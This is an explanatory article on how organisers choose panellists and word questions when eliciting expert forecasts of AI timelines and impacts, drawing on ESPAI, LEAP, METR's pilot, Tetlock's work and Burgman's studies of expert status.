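# Eliciting forecasts of AI timelines and impacts from experts who lack recognised credentials

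## What expert elicitation is and why AI forecasting has few recognised experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people's judgements as numbers, usually probabilities or dates, along with their reasons. In a methods chapter for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic and education policy, Baret, Révai and colleagues trace it to the need for a basis for decisions when scientific evidence is sparse or missing. The future of artificial intelligence is an extreme case, because no instrument measures how far off a machine with human-level abilities is. Much of what ministers, investors and researchers believe about the date therefore comes from asking people.

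To elicit a forecast, an organiser describes an event and a deadline precisely enough that somebody can later check whether the event happened in time. Each panellist (anyone whose judgement the study collects) then gives a probability. Many AI studies instead ask for the years by which the panellist sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event.

In the simplest format, the one-off survey, each person fills in a questionnaire once, alone, and the organiser takes the average or the median. Sandberg and Bostrom did this at a 2011 conference on human-level machine intelligence. Thirty of their 35 respondents gave dates for its arrival, with medians of 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives the result little weight because attendees at such a conference are disproportionately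 enthusiasts.

In a Delphi study, panellists answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own answers.

A standing panel keeps the same people for months or years, so researchers can see how their views change. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 330 computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, 60 forecasters with strong records, and a sample of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and practised forecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale that puts electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the practised forecasters' from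 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who responded cannot explain that rise, as it could in a survey with new respondents each time.

### Missing credentials and thin experience

All three formats depend on the organiser finding people worth asking. People who complain that AI forecasting "has no experts" usually conflate two difficulties that need different remedies.

People often have real knowledge of AI forecasting without a formal credential. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute on what would follow if AI began to automate AI research. It recruited eight "AI forecasting domain experts". One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine-learning research. The other three qualified through their experience of forecasting AI progress. METR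 concedes that the eight do not represent AI experts at large, but nothing suggests that it chose badly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the researchers checked, reports that most of the literature appears in organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms rather than indexed journals, but is still highly influential in government and industry. Independent forecasters, forum writers, policy staff and self-taught engineers may all know relevant things, and an organiser who recruits only from faculty lists will miss them.

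The other difficulty is that nobody, with or without a doctorate, has made many forecasts of the relevant kind and learned how they turned out. Recruiting more widely does not fix this, because a blogger has no more experience than a professor of seeing forecasts of human-level AI come true or fail. Some people wrongly infer that outsiders must be better forecasters because professors are unlikely to forecast well, while others wrongly infer that outsiders know nothing because they lack degrees.

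An organiser can address missing credentials by searching for capable forecasters and testing them, but limited experience restricts what any panel can deliver. The honest response to limited experience is to report wider uncertainty and ask more questions that will be answered early. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* treats superior, reproducible performance as part of the definition of expertise, but notes that some researchers identify experts by peer nomination, which may rest on credentials or reputation. By the performance standard, a field with no results yet has no demonstrated experts, even if its members know a great deal.

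### When experience produces good judgement

Psychologists had long disagreed about how good experts are. Those who studied decision-making kept finding flawed judgements, while cognitive scientists found experts superior to novices in nearly everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that each camp had generalised from the professions it happened to study, with the first studying clinical psychologists and the second studying physicists and similar experts. In his account, competence requires knowledge of the domain, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skill to make hard decisions, good decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. He thought earlier research had neglected the task. His review found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges,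 personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Intelligence analysts are probably no less clever or diligent than livestock judges, but their task is less suited to competent judgement.

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions he admired, so they expected to disagree. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen next, and long practice in that environment with quick, clear feedback. Experienced neonatal nurses can spot a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it, because there are signs to notice and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Share traders get plenty of feedback but have few valid cues to learn, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected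 in it.

Their article makes two further points that matter for choosing panellists. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because baseless and skilled intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. Expertise is also usually "fractionated", meaning that a professional is good at some tasks and bad at closely related ones, and neither they nor an onlooker can easily tell which are which.

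Weather forecasting meets these conditions especially well. Forecasters can check a temperature forecast against an undisputed measurement the next day, and the atmosphere follows the same physics from week to week. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters agreed closely. The forecasters beat an operational forecasting model and roughly matched a linear regression. Differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters, which is consistent with Shanteau's point. Even in this field, forecasters do less well at predicting hail.

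Someone forecasting human-level AI has almost none of the conditions that help experts judge well. The event will happen at most once, perhaps decades after the forecast, and people may then disagree about whether it has happened. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked AI timeline forecasting against Shanteau's list of task features and found only one clearly in its favour, that people expect some errors. They rated feedback among the most important features and noted that most AI experts get none. The paper became better known for a different claim, that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this claim rested on a misread spreadsheet column, and both authors accepted the correction, which does not affect their argument from task features.

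Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting close to zero validity, meaning that there is almost nothing to learn from practice. Some parts of AI forecasting are probably more tractable. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and the regular gains from scaling up models have real predictive value, but that the field as a whole lacks resolved forecasts, so nobody can check how well its probabilities match events. Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuition, so their criticism applies fully to a panellist who relies on a gut feeling about the year 2040, but only partly to one who builds an explicit model and tests its parts against data.

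Forecasters now get prompt feedback on short-range questions about AI. In the spring 2026 round of LEAP, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed three weeks later, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A panellist who answers such questions every month gets training somewhat like a weather forecaster's. Because expertise can be fractionated, that training may not carry over to forecasting the date of human-level AI or its effect on wages, and there are no results yet to show whether it does.

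### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome rarely shows whether a 70% forecast was right, so feedback on probabilities needs a rule. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen.

The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all the questions:

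Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing.

Because the error is squared, panellists get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A panellist who believes 80% and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.20, and so does hedging down to 60%.

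A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose it rains on half the days in some town. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another says 80% on half the mornings and 20% on the rest, and it rains on 80% and 20% of those days respectively. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.16, because they can partly distinguish wet days from dry ones.

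A forecaster can score well on one question by luck, so a track record needs many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that a tournament organiser with enough money start with thousands of forecasters and about a hundred questions. Forecasting of human-level AI has no answered questions from which to build such a record.

Superforecasters are people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, plus a small number whom the company Good Judgment has since certified for their results on its own platform. They are generalists, and their record is the closest thing forecasting has to a credential. However, they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions with near deadlines, which differ from questions about AI timelines and impacts.

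### Three kinds of knowledge

Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do draws on knowledge of AI systems, knowledge of how economies and societies absorb new technology, and skill in forecasting. Few people have all three. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares five groups that people often cite on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. It concludes that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". The five groups include forecasters from XPT, a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated long-run risks, and Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters who have studied AI closely.

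| Group and year of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | What the group knows best | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, 2025 | 2026 | AI systems, including unreleased ones | Reasons to hype; no forecasting expertise |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | AI systems | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, 2025 | 2027 | Near-term forecasting | Apparently drawn from people keen on AI |
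| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Near-term forecasting | Less knowledge of AI; answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | about 2029 | Forecasting, with more knowledge of AI | Selected for interest in AI |

The dates are hard to compare because the company leaders gave no clear definition, while the researchers were asked about machines that do every task better or more cheaply than people. The dates are also old. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, which used its own demanding definition of AGI, the median expert who assumed that AGI would arrive this century gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039.

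The groups in the last two rows both had strong forecasting records and used the same definition, yet their forecasts were 18 years apart. The gap may reflect Samotsvety's greater knowledge of AI, or it may reflect timing, since ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts and Samotsvety itself had given later dates in 2022. It may also reflect selection, because people who expect AI to matter are the ones who choose to study it. We can't separate these explanations using this comparison.

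One of Dan Mayland's forecasts shows what forecasting skill adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. He read the prize rules, found that two years must pass between publication and acceptance, and lowered his forecast to 2%, because a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025 to count. For 2030, which left more time for the two-year wait, he said 40%. A panellist who knew far more about AI but hadn't read the rules closely could have overestimated the chance for 2027.

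None of the five groups in the table is included for its knowledge of the economy or society, although half of what people want from these forecasts concerns those subjects. Mayland's other example, driverless cars, shows why that knowledge matters. They made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. If that share doubled every year, it would reach about 2.2% for 2027, which was Mayland's forecast. The median expert on the panel forecast 7.3%. Mayland attributed the gap to regulation and the city-by-city physical roll-out, which experts impressed by the technology may underrate.

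METR's pilot found a similar but much larger gap. Its eight experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and its ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. On extreme consequences for society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, a difference of at least 36-fold. Assuming a threefold speed-up did not close the gap. These figures are rough because only 18 people took part, but the groups disagreed far more about AI's effects on society than about AI progress, and METR had not chosen either group for expertise in those effects.

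## Deciding who counts as an expert

METR's pilot would have given very different forecasts of AI's effects on society depending on whether it had asked only its AI experts or only its superforecasters. The choice of panel can therefore determine much of the result.

Who should count as an expert depends partly on whether the organiser wants the most accurate forecast available or a record of what influential people believe, which a minister may want whether or not those people turn out to be right. LEAP's organisers lean towards recording influential beliefs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that they target the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. That makes sense for describing elite opinion, but it would produce an accurate forecast only if prominent people also forecast well, and the evidence on that is mixed.

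### The selection rules in use

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, invites people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Anyone can check who qualifies, and the organisers can't quietly leave out people whose opinions they dislike. However, a researcher who publishes on image recognition qualifies without ever having thought about when human-level AI will arrive. The rule excludes an economist who has spent ten years studying automation, as well as an engineer whose employer keeps their work secret. The resulting panel knows a lot about AI systems and probably much less about how economies adapt to them.

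Some organisers instead choose experts by citation count. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They note that this group was older and more senior than the average academic, and that the United States was strongly represented in it. Citations build up over decades, so this rule favours people whose best-known work may predate the methods that matter now.

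A rule based on employment includes people who know the subject but don't write papers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study from MIT with 272 panellists in 37 countries. Candidates qualified if they had spent two years in a relevant role, for instance at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or had made three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Policy documents counted as contributions, and so did well-circulated preprints if there was evidence that other people had taken them up. Somebody could therefore qualify with no degree, no peer-reviewed paper and no job in the field. Both routes still favour people who think AI risk is important enough to work on, and a preprint circulates most easily among readers who already agree with it.

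Peers can name capable people who appear in no database. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found 10 of their 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts. But people may recommend their friends, leaving a panel drawn from one circle of acquaintances. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking each person to suggest others who might disagree with them.

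The MIT team also published a self-nomination form. This is an easy way to find people the organisers don't know of, but it attracts those with strong views and time to spare. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them took part. This implies about 109 of the 272 panellists (40%) came through the form or the team's professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than experts in general.

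Superforecasters join panels because of their forecasting record. Almost no AI researcher has a comparable record, so an organiser who required one would lose most of the field's technical knowledge. Forecasters who built their record on short-term questions may also have learned habits that fail over longer periods. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock, the psychologist whose research group identified the superforecasters, observes that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. A forecaster who has learned to bet on the status quo over six months could do the same on a question about 2045 and may underestimate the change.

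The last option is to test candidates and admit those who do well. In principle this excludes nobody for lacking a degree or contacts in the field, but it does exclude people who won't sit a test, and it favours people who are good at whatever the test measures. Quick factual questions about current AI systems would favour people who follow the news closely, and they may or may not be good at forecasting wages.

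| Panel | Who qualifies | Whom the rule excludes | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Authors at leading AI venues | Economists, policy specialists, independent forecasters, company staff who don't publish | Strong on AI systems, weaker on the economy and on forecasting |
| LEAP | Prominent computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, with superforecasters and the public as separate groups | Capable people without a reputation | Towards established opinion |
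| Müller and Bostrom, theory group | People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Most technical researchers | Critical of large claims for AI |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI group | People at two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | Researchers with no interest in AGI | Committed to AGI as a research goal |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek group | Members of the Greek AI association, all published researchers | Everyone outside one national body | One country, and only 10% replied |
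| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited group | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | Younger researchers | Senior, technical, heavily American |
| MIT Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues | Two years in a relevant role, or three contributions | Generalist forecasters, newcomers | Towards concern about AI risk; 79% from Europe or North America |

### Whether status predicts accuracy

Most of these rules use some kind of status as a stand-in for accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether status predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, animal health and related fields, ranging from novices to people with 50 years' experience. Participants briefly described their careers to one another, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how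 well they expected each person to do on test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions in their field, discussed the group's answers and answered again.

The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their peers' ratings at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. This held even in workshops where most people were strangers and had only a minute-long introduction to judge by. Ratings also rose with years of experience (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84).

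Those ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each person's answers were from the truth, so a negative correlation means better-regarded people were more accurate. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

Status may still help a little. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative, which is the direction one would expect if it did. The groups were also small. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.444 to be significant, and in one workshop of 20 it was −0.441. The average across workshops was roughly −0.2, which would account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Any advantage from high status is therefore too small to choose a panel by. The evidence on experience is also indirect, because the researchers compared accuracy with peer regard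 and not with years in the job.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar check on 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Neither accuracy nor calibration clearly differed between people called "Dr" or "Professor" and the rest, between university and government staff, or between people recruited in different ways. As a partial exception, the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

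Burgman's participants estimated facts that somebody already knew. For forecasts, the main evidence is Tetlock's study of political experts, which ran for almost 20 years and included 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

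Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a crude rule that always predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Neither qualifications nor access to classified information distinguished the better forecasters from the worse. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowing more than an attentive reader of a good newspaper helps forecasters little, and they describe the added value of doctorates, chairs and Nobel Prizes as "disconcertingly close to zero".

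The better and worse forecasters did differ in how they thought. Tetlock called the better group foxes, meaning people who drew on many ideas and readily doubted themselves, and the worse group hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. An organiser might want to recruit foxes, but their advantage did not always hold. When Tetlock split questions such as whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios, the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. Once they had adjusted their answers to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

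There are good reasons not to read the study as showing that expertise is useless. Tetlock also tested undergraduates at Berkeley, and they did far worse than the experts, a result that Collins says commentators rarely mention. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the questions were hard and offered only sensible options, which raised the guessing baseline and gave experts no chance to show their knowledge by ruling out absurd answers. Tetlock and colleagues add that the experts had been promised anonymity and had no public competition to win, so they may not have tried their hardest. The results probably mean that knowing a field helps a good deal, but that further distinctions among people who already know it help very little.

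A forecasting record is a better guide, at least for questions like those that produced it. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, put its superforecasters together on elite teams each year. Tetlock and colleagues found that the superforecasters showed no drift back towards the average from one year to the next, although some experts had expected their luck to run out. Part of their success may come from being labelled superforecasters and from working with other strong forecasters, and the researchers had not yet run experiments to separate these effects from talent.

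That record also doesn't prove that superforecasters beat people who know the subject. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the available studies and found strong evidence that top forecasters outperform the public and simple models, but little robust evidence that they outperform domain experts. Good Judgment concedes that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual intelligence analyst in a 2013–14 study of the two groups.

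Armstrong and Sotala tried to compare expert and non-expert predictions about AI. They labelled 62 of 95 published predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Grace discovered that these labels were wrong because they came from a misread column, which recorded how a person had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert. Its "expert authority" entry could mean an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. Ray Kurzweil and four other well-known predictors were labelled expert for some predictions and non-expert for others.

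Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Researchers working on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27%, and everyone else in 13%. Half the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years out. The groups look different, but the samples are tiny, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with only 65 of the original 95 predictions. More importantly, neither version of the comparison measures accuracy, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived.

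### What credentials are good for

Status is only weakly linked to accuracy, which is a reason to stop ranking people by their credentials. Credentials are still worth considering because they do some things that the alternatives do badly.

Selecting panellists by publication at a named conference lets readers check who qualifies. If an organiser instead selects people who "understand AI deeply", readers can't verify the claim, and the organiser may simply be choosing people who agree with them. Credentials also make it harder for a movement with strong views about AI to take over a panel. Its members could fill a public nomination form in an afternoon, but the movement would need much longer to produce several hundred conference authors. Professions have biases too. AI researchers have staked their careers on AI mattering, and checking their publications doesn't remove that bias from a panel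 made up only of them.

Some questions also need technical knowledge. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists could not tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart, and they accepted that their panel's probabilities might be less well calibrated as a result. The Berkeley undergraduates show what can happen when panellists know too little. A sensible compromise is to accept a credential as evidence that somebody knows enough to answer, let people without one show this in other ways, and give no extra weight to further credentials.

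### How the make-up of a panel moves the answer

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows the effect clearly because they published each group's answers. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median was 2048 for the theory conference, 2050 for both the Greek association and the most-cited authors, and 2040 for the AGI conferences. The median for all groups combined was also 2040.

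The AGI group made the headline figure earlier because it supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Its response rate was 65%, against 49% for the theory conference, 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the conferences that supplied the AGI and theory groups, and they think this familiarity explains the difference in response rates. Averaging the four groups' medians with equal weight would have given 2047, seven years later than the headline figure. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in any such forecast, but it comes entirely from who replied.

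The groups differed more about the long-run effects of such machines. The AGI group gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, the theory group 18%, the most-cited authors 8% and the Greek association 6%. A newspaper could have reported either a 24% or a 6% chance of catastrophe from the same survey, depending on which group it treated as the experts.

Field and colleagues looked for the reasons for such differences. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they approached. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewees discussed whether AI would automate AI research and set off explosive growth, with each generation of systems building a better one faster. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating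 the research. Academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth.

The interviewees offered several explanations for the gap between company researchers and academics. One company researcher described watching confident predictions of failure prove false year after year. If closeness to the work explains the gap, an organiser choosing a panel should listen more to company staff. Others said that believers leave academia to join the companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. If those explanations are right, the organiser should listen to company staff less. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

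These interviews can't show which explanation is right. The sample was small and not random, and one researcher developed the themes alone. The team used Claude for some classifications, and staff from Anthropic, which makes Claude, were among the interviewees.

LEAP's organisers found no such split between professions. Over the first three survey rounds, they compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, on every question where a higher or lower forecast clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. LEAP's panel is much larger than Field and colleagues' was, so this is strong evidence against the idea that economists as a group are sceptics and industry staff are enthusiasts.

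Both findings can be true. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panellists worked at five leading AI companies, so averaging them with the rest of industry could hide a gap between those 20 and academics. LEAP's questions were also mostly about measurable things, such as the share of working hours that AI assists, whereas Field and colleagues asked about a scenario that some academics regard as disreputable. An organiser who sorts a panel by discipline may miss the division that matters for a particular question.

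### Conflicts of interest

Company staff are hard to replace as forecasters because they see systems before release and know which research is going well. However, their incentives make it hard to trust them completely. They may own shares whose value depends on people believing that advanced AI is near, and they have reason to play down harms that could bring regulation. These incentives probably push their errors towards early dates and mild consequences, although none of these studies measured that.

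Other panellists have interests as well. A charity that works on AI risk finds it easier to raise money if the risk looks large. A professor who has spent a decade arguing that current methods will fail has a reputation to protect. Organisers can have interests too. Müller and Bostrom told the people they invited that the answers would feed into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence.

Saeri and colleagues declare that their core team had no competing interests and that some panellists may have worked for organisations with commercial or policy stakes. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of those interests. This is only partly convincing. Anonymity frees employees to disagree with their employer, but it doesn't correct a bias they sincerely hold, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that many panellists share. If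 a quarter of a panel gives probabilities 20 points too high, they raise the panel's mean by 5 points.

A better approach is to ask every panellist about their employer, shareholdings and main source of funding, and to publish the forecast with and without those who have a direct financial stake. Readers need to know if the two figures are far apart, but if they are close, the conflict hardly matters for that question. Excluding company staff altogether would avoid such conflicts of interest but lose knowledge that few other people have.

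### Admitting people without credentials

An organiser who wants self-taught engineers, independent forecasters or forum writers on a panel needs a way to tell the capable ones from the merely confident. None of the studies above tested a complete procedure for this, so the steps below are based partly on their evidence and partly on judgement.

The organiser should first check that candidates understand the question. Burgman and colleagues recommend testing people on the kinds of question they will later answer. For a timeline study, a candidate might read the definition of human-level AI and decide whether three invented cases meet it, then name one development that would move their forecast date later and one that would move it earlier. The organiser should set the pass mark in advance and give professors the same test. Fear of offending them is probably exaggerated, since only one of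 the 124 people at Burgman's workshops refused to let the researchers use their estimates.

Organisers should then recruit through more than one network. The MIT team used four routes, and organisers can add trade associations, forecasting sites and open advertisements. In the Great Barrier Reef study, people found through advertisements, conferences and personal contacts performed about equally well. This suggests that wider recruitment need not lower quality, but the evidence is weak because only seven people had answered an advertisement.

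Panellists may still all agree with one another after wider recruitment, so organisers should look for dissenters. They can easily copy Field and colleagues, who asked people to recommend others who might disagree with them. Listing the main positions on the question before recruiting also helps, because organisers can then check that the panel includes someone who holds each one. The aim is to hear arguments the panel would otherwise miss. This doesn't require equal numbers for every position, which would make a fringe view look as widely held as a mainstream one.

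Variety matters more than size once a panel is past a certain point. Suppose that individual panellists' errors on a probability question have a standard deviation of σ, and that any two panellists' errors correlate at ρ, because they read the same forums or work for similar employers. The error of the average of n panellists then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each panellist's forecast has a typical error (σ) of 20 percentage points and the correlation between panellists' errors (ρ) is 0.3, the average of ten forecasts has a typical error of 12.2 points. Increasing the panel to a hundred people reduces the error only to 11.1 points, and a thousand people reduce it to 11.0. If more varied recruitment lowered ρ to 0.1, a panel of ten would have a typical error of 8.7 points, less than that of the thousand-person panel with ρ at 0.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody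 knows ρ for forecasts of human-level AI. It is probably not small, because so many panellists have read the same few arguments.

The organiser should fix the panel's size and the number of places for each subgroup before seeing any answers. Otherwise it is too easy to keep recruiting until the result looks right, or to let one enthusiastic community fill the panel, as participants in AGI conferences partly filled Müller and Bostrom's. Each subgroup needs enough members for its results to be worth reporting. If answers within each subgroup have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 25 members has a standard error of 4 points, and a gap of less than about 11 points between two such subgroups could easily be due to chance.

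The organiser should publish how many panellists came by each route, what they do for a living and who pays them. It should also publish results for each subgroup, with people who lack credentials as a separate one. Readers who distrust this subgroup can then set its answers aside, and once some questions have resolved, anyone can check whether that distrust was justified.

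## Writing questions that panellists can answer

A well-chosen panel can still produce misleading forecasts if its members misread the question, or if a small change in wording would have changed their answers. Wording matters in every survey, but it matters more when respondents have little practice at making the estimate. A weather forecaster who estimates the chance of rain every morning will probably give much the same answer however the organiser phrases the question. Few AI researchers have a ready-made date for the automation of every job, so most have to work one out on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and the wording affects what does.

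ESPAI respondents also form their answers quickly. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, it takes about 15 minutes, and only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest.

### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI offers unusually good evidence of how wording affects answers. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, so a large difference between the answers to each version is unlikely to come from differences between the respondents.

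*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". Others forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), defined as "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

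Respondents expect full automation of labour (FAOL) about seventy years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap was at least as large in earlier rounds. But an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive before HLMI or soon after it.

| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
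|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

A question's wording can reverse the apparent trend in forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 26 years later. Some of this difference may be noise, since only 97 people answered about FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is better evidence of a real change in opinion than a shift in only one of them.

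Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and how the numbers should be used depends on the cause. Respondents may have had the same event in mind and answered differently because of the wording. In that case neither date measures a settled belief, and quoting 2047 alone as what AI researchers think is misleading. An honest user would give both dates and treat the decades between them as part of the uncertainty.

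The instructions also differed in that only the HLMI group, whose date was 2047, had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If the FAOL group allowed for wars or economic collapse, its date of 2116 is a forecast for the real world, which is what a planner should want. But disruption would have to be severe to explain the gap. Suppose that without it, machines had an 80% chance of being able to do every job by 2116. To bring that chance down to 50%, disruption would have to prevent this in three-eighths of the futures in which it would otherwise happen.

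The FAOL group also worked through examples first. They gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Neither definition is met until machines can do the hardest job or task. The HLMI group wasn't prompted to think about hard cases, so the FAOL group's 2116 may be the more considered forecast. But working through details doesn't always help. When Tetlock split up his question about Canada, the foxes' probabilities added up to more than 2 instead of 1.

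Finally, the two groups may have pictured different events. Grace and colleagues suspect, from testing questions, that some people think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have taken FAOL to mean that machines had actually replaced workers, despite the instruction. Both dates could then be useful for different purposes, but nobody should compare or average them.

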